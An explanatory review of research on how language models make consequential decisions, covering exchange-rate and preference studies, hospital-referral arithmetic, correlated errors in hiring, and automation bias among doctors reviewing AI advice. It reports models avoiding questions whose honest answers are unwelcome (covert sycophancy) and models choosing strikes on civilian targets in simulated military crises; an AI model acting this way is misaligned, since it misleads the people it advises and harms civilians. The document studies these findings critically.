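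The researchers have responded to some of the criticism. They regard a model that picks the option labelled A even when the two outcomes are swapped as indifferent, so averaging over both orders correctly gives a 50% preference. They also acknowledge that the exchange rates come much closer to one when a model can reason before it answers. This is a large concession in practice, because an organisation would probably let a model reason before trusting it with decisions about lives. The published rates are better read as a record of answers given without reasoning first.

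Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* repeats the original study with a similar method. It cites that study's rate for GPT-4o of roughly 20 American lives to one Nigerian life. Such reruns can show whether a pattern persists, but if they keep the original format, they can't answer objections to it.

### Choices that a model has to carry out

The choices in these experiments had no consequences for the model or anyone else. Economists distrust people's hypothetical answers for this reason, and some researchers have tried to get closer to real choices. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared a model's general principles with its choices in specific scenarios. For example, it asked the model whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five, and then described a runaway trolley under the model's control.

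Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the trolley problem is hypothetical too. In their experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they chose. The tasks included questions from Quora and work from 44 occupations. The researchers regard the work itself as the stake. Having to do the work makes the choice more real than a trolley problem, but it is unclear whether a model loses anything by doing one task instead of another.

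The models showed several stable preferences. They chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The comparison held output length fixed, so the difference wasn't just a preference for writing less. Almost every model also preferred questions that invited the kind of reflective essay models write when they can choose any topic.

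A third preference matters more for advice: all 20 models preferred to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. They measured the effect at 310 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means a model would choose the more comfortable of two otherwise equally attractive questions about 86% of the time. However, a model assisting a doctor doesn't usually get to choose which patient to answer, and the experiment didn't test whether the models gave worse answers to uncomfortable questions.

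More capable models had more coherent preferences. On the Quora questions, the correlation between a model's score on a general intelligence index and its rate of circular choices was −0.67. Excluding models that strongly favoured an option because it was listed first, or because it was listed second, weakened the correlation only slightly, to −0.60. For the occupational tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Some of the apparent gain in coherence may therefore come from stronger models being less sensitive to the order of the options.

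A model's preferences may also have no effect on the quality of its work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to models' choices and tried to use the outcomes the models preferred as incentives. Judges compared pairs of finished work without knowing which piece came with the more attractive outcome. The outcomes had no reliable effect on quality, and the judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs a tie. The two outcomes in each pair usually had very different utilities, so a lack of contrast between them is unlikely to explain the result. A preference ranking can predict a model's next forced choice very well even if those preferences have little influence on its other behaviour.

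### Trusting a person or an algorithm

A model that helps with decisions may have to weigh a specialist's opinion against the output of another program. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared models' stated trust in these sources with their behavior. In mid-2024, the researchers asked eight models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms for 27 tasks. Every model rated the experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points on a 100-point scale.

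The researchers then showed the same models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials, so an ideal model would bet on the expert half the time. The models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks. In the task about students' performance, they chose the algorithm in 69.9% of trials. In the heart disease task, they chose the algorithm in 52.8% of trials and the cardiologist in 34.6%, and made no clear choice in the rest.

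The mismatch is striking, but the two tests differed in more than the type of question. The models gave their ratings without seeing a track record, but had to read one to place their bets. A model could rate cardiologists highly in general and still misread a list of predictions. The labels did matter, though, since the models showed no comparable preference when both predictors were algorithms with neutral names.

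Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 families. The average gap in trust was close to zero, the models were much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and the mismatch between ratings and bets had shrunk and slightly reversed. A correction that a hospital had designed for the 2024 bias would no longer have been needed for these models.

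### Good scores in gambling tasks

Models can also choose very well in simple games. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three standard psychological tasks. In one, players repeatedly draw cards from four decks and must learn that the decks with the biggest immediate rewards lose money in the long run. All five models beat the human players, and four came close to the best known strategies.

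In another task, a coin was hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. Players could see how many boxes were each colour and bet on where the coin was. People bet cautiously when the split was six to four and much more when it was nine to one. OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 bet around 90% of what they could at any odds and scored highest. Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30% and did worse than people. All five models also acted as if likely events were more likely, and unlikely events less likely, than the stated odds implied.

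The rigid betting of o4-mini and DeepSeek is sensible if the only goal is a high average score. With six boxes against four, a bet of 90 points gains 18 points on average (0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 90), while a bet of 25 gains only 5. A player who fears a large loss has good reason to bet less. "Near-optimal" here means near-optimal under the game's scoring rule, which may differ from a hospital's.

A model that consistently treats a 10% risk as 5% would refer too few patients but still pass the tests from the diagnosis experiments, which are designed to allow for such distortions.

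### How coherent models are

In these experiments, models' decisions are largely coherent within a fixed question format but much less so across formats. When GPT-4o must choose between two lives, its choices fit a single ranking 92% of the time, but part of that ranking disappears when it can answer that the lives are equal. In diagnosis, one set of costs explains most of a model's decisions, but the costs change when the prompt includes a probability.

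*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one set of dollar values can explain all of a model's answers about what flights, apartment rentals and hotel rooms are worth to a person with stated preferences. The questions take several forms. For example, suppose a model values one flight at $300 and another at $250. If they cost $200 and $180, their net values are $100 and $70, so the model should recommend the first flight and judge it the better offer by $30. The model's answers were not consistent with one another. If the person's preferences can be expressed in dollars at all, at least some of the answers must therefore misjudge what the person wants.

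More capable models are often, but not always, more coherent. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the only model without reversals in the diagnosis experiments, but its fitted costs explained 74.6% of its ordinary decisions, compared with 82.2% for the minimal-reasoning version. Near-constant deferral may account for some of that difference, which is a reason to look at the decisions behind a score.

A cost function estimated from a model's choices is best treated as a description of that model on one task with one prompt. A hospital that wants to know how its assistant weighs a missed illness should estimate the costs with the exact prompt it plans to use, including any risk score and the option to defer. It should repeat the estimate whenever the prompt or the model changes.

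## How coherent decisions still cause harm

Even a model that passes every test of coherence can harm patients. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Coherence requires only that a model's beliefs, priorities and choices fit together.
2. False beliefs and unacceptable priorities can fit a set of choices just as well as true beliefs and acceptable priorities.
3. A choice that follows from a false belief or an unacceptable priority can harm someone.

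A model can therefore be perfectly coherent and still consistently wrong, even after training for coherence. Yamin and colleagues started with six small models that, when answering without reasoning, contradicted their own stated probabilities in a quarter to a half of decisions. After training, three of the models wrote out their reasoning and misapplied the costs in fewer than 2% of decisions in familiar formats. But the training used each model's own probabilities, right or wrong, so a model that underestimated a risk learned to act on the underestimate more reliably.

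### The cost of a consistent mistake

Suppose the hospital assistant reads letters about 1,000 patients. Of these, 300 have a 20% chance of illness and 700 have a 2% chance, so on average 60 patients in the first group and 14 in the second are ill. The hospital assigns a harm of 9 to a missed illness and 1 to a false alarm, so its referral threshold is 10%.

The hospital's own rule refers the 300 and sends the 700 home. That produces 240 false alarms and 14 missed illnesses:

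240 × 1 + 14 × 9 = 366

(Finding those last 14 patients would take 686 more needless referrals, which is why the best rule still misses them.)

Now take a perfectly coherent model that has accurate probabilities but weighs both errors equally. Its threshold is 50%, so it refers nobody and misses all 74 illnesses:

74 × 9 = 666

A third model has the right weights but flips 10% of its decisions at random. In the first group, it refers 270 patients, of whom 216 are healthy, and sends home 30, of whom 6 are ill. In the second group, it refers 70, of whom 68.6 are healthy on average, and sends home 630, of whom 12.6 are ill:

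(216 + 68.6) × 1 + (6 + 12.6) × 9 = 452

| | False alarms | Missed illnesses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's rule | 240 | 14 | 366 |
| Coherent model, equal weights | 0 | 74 | 666 |
| Right weights, 10% random flips | 284.6 | 18.6 | 452 |

The erratic model costs 86 more than the hospital's rule, and the coherent one costs 300 more. Flipping every decision would bring the total cost to 1,226, so each percentage point of random flips adds 8.6. The erratic model would have to flip about 35% of its decisions to cost as much as the coherent one.

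Wrong weights aren't always this harmful. A model that treats a missed illness as six times as bad as a false alarm has a threshold of about 14%. It refers the same 300 patients as the hospital, so the total harm is the same, 366. Any ratio between 4 and 49 leads to the same decisions here. A wrong ratio does harm only when it moves the threshold past some patients' risks, so a hospital needs to know how its patients' risks are distributed as well as the model's ratio.

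A false belief can do the same damage as a wrong priority. Suppose the assistant has the right weights but thinks patients with a 20% chance of illness have a 5% chance. It again refers nobody, and the loss is 666. If it also flips 10% of its decisions at random, the loss is 692. Training that removed every flip would reduce the loss by 26, and correcting the probabilities would reduce it by a further 300.

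### Why consistent errors do not average out

The hospital can reduce noise by running each letter through the model three times and following the majority. If the flips are independent, the majority departs from the hospital's rule only when at least two runs flip, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). This lowers the cost from 452 to about 390. Repeated runs leave the equal-weights model's cost at 666 because it gives the same answer each time.

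Consistent errors also repeatedly affect the same people. The equal-weights model sends a patient with a 20% risk home at every visit. The erratic model sends that patient home one time in ten, so if the patient comes back for a fresh decision, the chance of being sent home twice is only 1%.

Agreement between runs is therefore poor evidence that a decision is right. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, measured the two separately. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 each received a table of gene statistics and had to pick out the genes that met a stated criterion, ten times per task. The reference standard was the output of DESeq2, a widely used statistical program. Riasat compared lists with the Jaccard index:

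J = number of genes on both lists / number of genes on at least one list

In one task, the models had to name the top 20 genes from a set of borderline genes. Each model gave the same list in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the reference exactly (J = 1), GPT-5.2's shared five genes with it (J = 0.14), and Claude's shared none (J = 0). A tester who checked only whether the runs agreed would have missed these differences.

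The study used a single dataset, so it can't rank these models in general. In another task, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table, which suggests it may have failed to read the table at all. The tasks measure stability, which is narrower than coherence because it only concerns whether repeated answers match. Even so, they show that a model can repeat a serious error exactly.

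### One supplier, many employers

If one hospital wrongly sends a patient home, the patient can go to another, but this helps less if both hospitals use the same model. The best real-world evidence on this problem comes from hiring, because job seekers apply to many employers and some suppliers screen applicants for many of those employers.

Bommasani and colleagues studied the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and an algorithm, which isn't a language model, determines whether they are recommended for a position. Some employers share an algorithm. Even different algorithms often use the same data, because the company reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days.

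Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were turned down by the algorithms for all four. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were turned down for all ten. On average, the algorithms turned down 41.8% of applications. If decisions were independent and every position had this rejection rate, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be turned down for all of them (0.418⁴), and about one in 6,000 of those who applied to ten. For every number of applications, the observed rate also exceeded the researchers' more careful baseline, which allowed for each position's own rejection rate.

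They then ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's algorithms. Every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But nobody applies for every job, so the researchers simulated applications to a plausible range of positions. Applicants needed to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Shared software is a likely cause, but comparing the results with a baseline of independent decisions can't prove it, because even recruiters who never spoke to one another would tend to turn down the same weak applicants. The researchers also analysed an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, and found that total rejections closely matched the independent baseline. However, the designers of that experiment made their applicants about equally appealing, which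 removed much of the ordinary reason for employers to agree. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the rejected applicants would have done the jobs, so their study is stronger evidence of repeated rejection than of repeated error.

### Different models with the same mistakes

Models from different suppliers often make the same mistakes, so buying from several suppliers may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement would occur even between unrelated models, because some wrong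 options are more tempting than others. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched, even when they came from different companies.

Shared mistakes weaken the safeguard of having one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

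The researchers also had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against job descriptions, and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰), but when the firms used a mix of language models, about 20% got none. Part of that 20% may be justified, because all the firms in each simulated market advertised the same job and some applicants may have been unsuited to it.

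Fine-tuning seems to make models agree more. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten models from ten developers, each before and after fine-tuning. The models repeatedly chose which of two applicants to interview, across 76 occupations. An applicant counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time. Ten models choosing independently at random would exclude about 1% of applicants, and ten identical models about half. The pretrained models excluded 5.6% and the fine-tuned ones 17.3%.

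Most of the added agreement probably came from better judgement, since the fine-tuned models' choices followed applicants' qualifications more closely. But fine-tuning also lowered older applicants' chance of selection by an average of 3.6 percentage points. The fine-tuned models excluded 20.1% of older applicants and 14.5% of younger ones. All ten favoured younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 points, so an employer who switched from one of these models to another would still have a model biased against older applicants.

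### Whether shared errors exclude more people

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that these exclusion rates are misleading because they leave out how a labour market works. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one however the employers choose. If every firm uses the same ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. A candidate rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, because the best candidates are no longer available.

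Kim and colleagues' simulations support part of this. When each firm had one job to fill, the applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms used the same model, because the most popular candidates received several offers and could choose. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to find a job, compared with seven times as likely when firms ranked applicants at random.

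If the number of jobs is fixed, the argument holds for how many people go without one, but it doesn't determine who they are. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that a single model with an extreme bias would shut out a whole group, while a mix of models might not, but they point out that a mix can also exclude a group by accident. Which risk is greater depends on the available models' biases. A mix offers little protection against a bias that all the models share, like the age bias that Bone and colleagues found.

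The argument is much weaker in medicine. Rejecting one applicant leaves the job open for another, but missing one patient's illness doesn't give another patient a correct diagnosis. It may free a specialist appointment for someone else, which matters if appointments are scarce. Otherwise, when every hospital misses the illness in the same patients, nobody gains anything to offset the harm.

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously another objection, that many separate judgements contain more information than one. They simulated firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, with each firm seeing every candidate's true quality plus some random error. Firms that made separate judgements hired better people than firms that shared one judgement. Sharing the average of all the separate judgements worked best, because independent errors partly cancel. But they note that real errors are often correlated,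 and averaging can't remove a mistake that every model makes.

### Choosing a model as choosing a level of harm

An organisation that doesn't set its own priorities gets the ones its chosen model applies. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested this in simulated military crises. In each simulation, one model controlled six fictional countries for 14 turns, and each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30 that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Five of the actions were attacks on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. These attacks conflict with the legal duty to distinguish civilians from military targets.

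GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each ran 30 simulations. Llama attacked at least one civilian target in 66.7% of them, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90. Moving the crisis between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East made no significant difference to these results.

Such strikes were rare among a model's decisions. Each simulation had 252 actions, with six countries each taking three actions per turn for 14 turns. Llama chose a civilian target in about 1.4% of them, while a program choosing at random would have done so in about 17%, or 42 times per simulation. But a choice that is rare in any single decision is likely to happen at least once over hundreds of them. The expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power station, also rose from 16.5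 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test with one question per scenario would miss this escalation.

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for military planning means choosing how often it will break the law and how much civilian harm it will tolerate. The results support this for Llama and Gemini, where the gap is too large to be chance, but they don't clearly distinguish GPT-4o from Gemini. The absolute rates are a poor guide to a real war, because half the available actions were strikes, the casualty figures came from a few past attacks, and no human officers played the same scenarios for comparison. All three models are also old now. The benchmark didn't test coherence, so the results don't show whether the civilian strikes came from a stable priority or from occasional lapses. A commander would need to know which, because having the model plan each turn several times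 and following the majority would only make lapses rarer.

### Why a consistent error may be easier to fix

One good reason to prefer a model that errs consistently is that as few as ten letters can expose the problem. If the hospital sent the equal-weights assistant ten letters about patients with a 20% risk, the assistant would refer none of the patients. If it were instead following the hospital's rule with a 10% chance of reversing each decision, the chance of that result would be one in ten billion.

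The hospital can fix this by asking the assistant only for a probability and applying its own 10% threshold, which cuts the cost from 666 to 366. Running the erratic model three times per letter reduces its cost only to about 390. Applying the hospital's own threshold is also more dependable than telling a model which costs to use, since such instructions sometimes moved models' decisions in the wrong direction.

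Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination across a whole market is easier to trace when one algorithm produces every outcome than when many algorithms interact. In the pymetrics research, for example, the algorithms always gave the same output for the same input, so the researchers could replay applicants through hundreds of them, which nobody could do with human recruiters. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* reports that about 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have advanced if they had been recommended for each position as often as that position's most favoured group.

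But someone has to run the right test to find the harm. The company's own researchers had earlier pooled all the positions and found no gap large enough to prompt legal scrutiny. In the hospital, a physician reviewing referrals one at a time might see nothing odd in sending home a patient who is 80% likely to be healthy. Reviewers also sometimes follow bad advice that they could have spotted.

Applying the hospital's threshold also works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model estimates a 20% risk as 5%, the threshold won't correct that error, and the model's decisions will look as consistent as before. The hospital can find the error only by comparing the probabilities with what happened to patients. The case for preferring consistent errors is therefore strong when only the model's priorities are wrong, but much weaker when its probabilities are wrong.

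### Whether less bias means better decisions

Dentella and colleagues argue that a model with fewer cognitive biases is not necessarily better or more neutral. They give the example of a self-driving car that is heading for three pedestrians but could turn and hit one person instead. A car biased toward inaction drives on. Without that bias, somebody still has to decide which outcome is worse, because the car hits someone either way. They also warn that people already trust automated tools too much, and that efforts to remove bias encourage people to believe the result is impartial.

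Developers could try to remove all cognitive biases from a model, or keep those that work well in practice. The second approach needs specialists and ethical judgement, because people can disagree about what counts as working well.

The figures for the 1,000 patients support this view of priorities. By the hospital's standard, giving both errors equal weight is the most harmful of the three policies, even though it may look like a neutral default. A nine-to-one ratio isn't neutral either, because it reflects the hospital's judgement about how bad a missed illness is.

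A hospital can remove random noise from decisions without first deciding how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm, so their claim that every correction requires such a judgement goes too far. Whatever weights the hospital gives these errors, the best rule for those weights already gives each patient the decision with the lowest expected loss. Flipping decisions at random can't reduce that loss and will usually raise it.

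Sensitivity to wording is a harder case. Suppose the assistant refers 40% of patients when letters use one phrasing and 20% when they use another. Physicians can agree that the phrasing shouldn't matter and still disagree about whether the assistant should refer 40%, 20% or some other share. The right share depends on the patients' risks and on how bad a missed referral is compared with an unnecessary one. Dentella and colleagues are right that removing the bias can't determine that share.

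## What happens when a person reviews the model's advice

Organisations often respond to the risk of a biased model by having a person make the final decision. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. In a survey cited by HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review. Human review protects people only if reviewers reject the model's bad advice and follow its good advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and ignore information that contradicts it, makes this harder.

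### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

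Those suggestions were simple ratings, but text from a language model can mislead doctors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

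Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if scores on the other half were unaffected, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

The trial had no group without advice, so it can't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did include that comparison. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

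### Advice that arrives first

Cotterill, a trainee clinical scientist, argues that a model's advice causes most of its harm when the doctor sees it before starting to think about the case. If the model leaves out the right diagnosis, the doctor may never consider it, and a senior colleague who checks the result may not notice the omission either.

Having doctors record their own judgement before seeing the model's advice may not work better than showing them the advice first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the two approaches with 70 US doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the model's diagnoses before giving their own, and the other wrote down their diagnoses first and could then revise them. Doctors who saw the advice first scored 85%, while the others scored 75% before they saw it and 82% afterwards.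 The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, but the doctors who saw the advice first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps.

This doesn't show that early advice is safe, because the model alone scored almost 90%, so following it usually helped, and the researchers inserted no errors into its advice. They also found that the model followed the doctor when doctors went first and pasted in their answers. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the model did. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore store the doctor's judgement where the model can't read it.

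### Advice that persuades by its wording

*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model's wording can mislead people even when its facts are right. It defines rhetorical misalignment as presenting information in a way that leads people to make worse decisions than they would if they used the same information rationally.

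The study included 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. Each participant answered about six questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change the answer. On average across the models, 2.81% of answers changed from right to wrong and 17.3% from wrong to right, a net gain of 14.5 percentage points. Accuracy over all 939 answers rose by less, from 45.7% to 57.5%, because the weaker models accounted for more of the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro caused no changes from right to wrong, while a small fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 caused them in 6.6% of answers.

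The net gain depends on how often the participants were right to begin with. Roughly 6% of initially right answers became wrong, and roughly 32% of initially wrong ones became right. If a specialist who is already right in 90 of 100 cases changed answers at the same rates, they would lose about five right answers and gain about three. Real specialists may be harder to sway, but a hospital can't assume that advice that helps trainees will also help specialists.

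The experiment also can't show how much of the harm came from wording, because nobody read a neutral version of the same analysis. Some people were simply following wrong advice. Participants abandoned a right answer 10.3% of the time when the model was wrong and 5.6% when it was right. The 5.6% is better evidence of a problem with presentation, because the advice was correct. In one case, a participant had correctly taken a patient's good hearing as reassuring, but switched to a wrong answer after the model emphasised that earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss.

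To test the effect of wording alone, Cheng and colleagues had several models write analyses from the same facts. They then had DeepSeek-V3.1 answer the questions twice, once as a rational doctor and once as a doctor with common cognitive biases. With GPT-5.1's wording, the two simulated doctors scored almost the same (92.3% and 91.9%). With Llama 3.1 8B's wording, the biased doctor scored 74.0% and the rational one 80.1%. This suggests that stronger models' wording does less harm, although a model told to act biased is a poor substitute for a real doctor.

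### The effort of disagreeing

A reviewer can accept a recommendation after reading it, but may have to work through the whole case again to reject it. People defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat, so some patients received unnecessary drugs.

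A good explanation might make the model's advice easier to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI, and the other two formats made no significant difference.

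When GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the ranked list gave the same wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 25% to 31% for those who saw either a diagnosis alone or step-by-step reasoning. Step-by-step reasoning therefore didn't make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting errors than a diagnosis alone. Part of its advantage came from GPT-4 being right more often, in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. These comparisons rest on few errors, because GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format.

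Explanations are even less useful against a hidden bias, such as the ethnic bias that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions, because the bias seldom appears in the model's stated reasons.

### Reviewers who adopt or share the model's bias

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether people correct racial bias in hiring recommendations. Across 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations, 528 participants read five résumés at a time and chose three candidates to interview. The researchers compared White candidates with Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates whose work histories were similarly strong. The résumés signalled race through names and memberships in student and community groups. All the candidates were men.

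Participants chose White and non-White candidates equally often with no AI advice or unbiased advice. When the simulated AI had a moderate bias, modelled on real systems, they followed its preferences. When it recommended candidates from only one racial group, they chose that group about 90% of the time. They followed it even when it reversed common stereotypes, for example by recommending only non-White candidates for high-status jobs. People can therefore pass on a model's bias even if they didn't show that bias on their own.

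An individual participant who accepted the model's recommendation may not have been careless, because doing so is a reasonable way to break a tie between candidates who are about equally good. The bias shows up only across many shortlists.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. They largely ignored the advice of both, according to EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission's account of the same project. According to a later summary by EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair AI reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it. Some of the bias therefore probably came from the professionals, and a reviewer who shares a model's bias is unlikely to correct it.

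### When advice reduces human bias

AI advice can also make people less biased. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British organisation that applies behavioural science to policy, tested this in August 2025 by randomly assigning 3,793 UK and US adults to four groups (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). The first group had no AI, the second could choose to consult a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the third had to send it at least one message before answering. The fourth also had to use the model, but it asked questions to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

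The trial covered four biases. In the sunk cost test, for example, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then learned of a better room that was free. The money already spent shouldn't affect the choice, but people were more likely to keep the hotel when they had paid more. The table compares the group without AI to the group that had to consult the model that gave answers.

| Bias | What BIT measured | No AI | Had to consult the AI |
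|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Increase in people keeping the hotel after a larger payment | 29 points | 16 points |
| Outcome bias | Increase in people switching to a worse taxi route after one unlucky trip | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Change in the median estimate of daily US births after a high random number | about 24,000 | about 2,000 |
| Decoy effect | Drop in people choosing a cheap subscription after BIT added a poor, expensive option | 10 points | 30 points |

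The decoy effect got worse because the model's advice contradicted itself. The advice included a correct explanation that the poor option was there to make a similar, better one look attractive, but then recommended the better one because it compared well with the poor one.

Encouraging reflection did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, though it did make people's answers more consistent across two versions of a trolley problem. On the other questions, the most effective advice was usually a direct answer. In the anchoring test, for instance, a participant could copy the model's estimate of US births. Such deference helps when the model is right, but it also misled the physicians in Pakistan. The benefit of the advice didn't carry over to new sunk cost and decoy questions that participants answered without AI.

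Uneven dropout makes these results less certain. In the group without AI, 94% of participants finished, compared with 70% of those who had to consult the model and 65% of those in the reflection group. BIT calculated that some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse if the people who left would have answered very differently from those who stayed.

### Testing the person and the model together

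We can't tell from a model's score alone how well people will decide with its help. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

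Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as the earlier trial. Their model alone did about as well as the earlier one, but their doctors gained 7 to 10 points from using it. The researchers credit their system's design, which compared the doctor's reasoning with the model's and criticised both. Familiarity with AI may also have helped, because only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

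Validation should therefore test the person and the model together. Suppose the hospital assistant gives a wrong recommendation on 100 of 1,000 letters. If physicians review all 1,000 and correct 60 of these errors but also overturn 45 of the 900 right recommendations, 85 decisions are still wrong, only 15 fewer than without review. A test that counted only the corrected errors would put the reduction at 60.

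Once the model has passed tests on its own, the hospital can measure both rates by giving physicians simulated cases that include some deliberately wrong recommendations. Recording each physician's judgement before and after the advice shows which changes helped and which did harm, even if the order of judgement and advice makes little difference to accuracy. The simulation should include the interruptions and time pressure of ordinary work, because a doctor who checks advice carefully in a study may not have time to do so in a clinic. Most randomised trials have used written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

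Warnings about doubtful advice can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating colour-coded red, amber or green. The ratings were based on the average judgement of three language models. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't.

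The trial can't show which signal helped. It may also overstate how well the traffic light would work in practice, because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. Other models might easily detect an inserted error but make the same real errors as the model giving the advice, and the light could then be green even though the advice is wrong.

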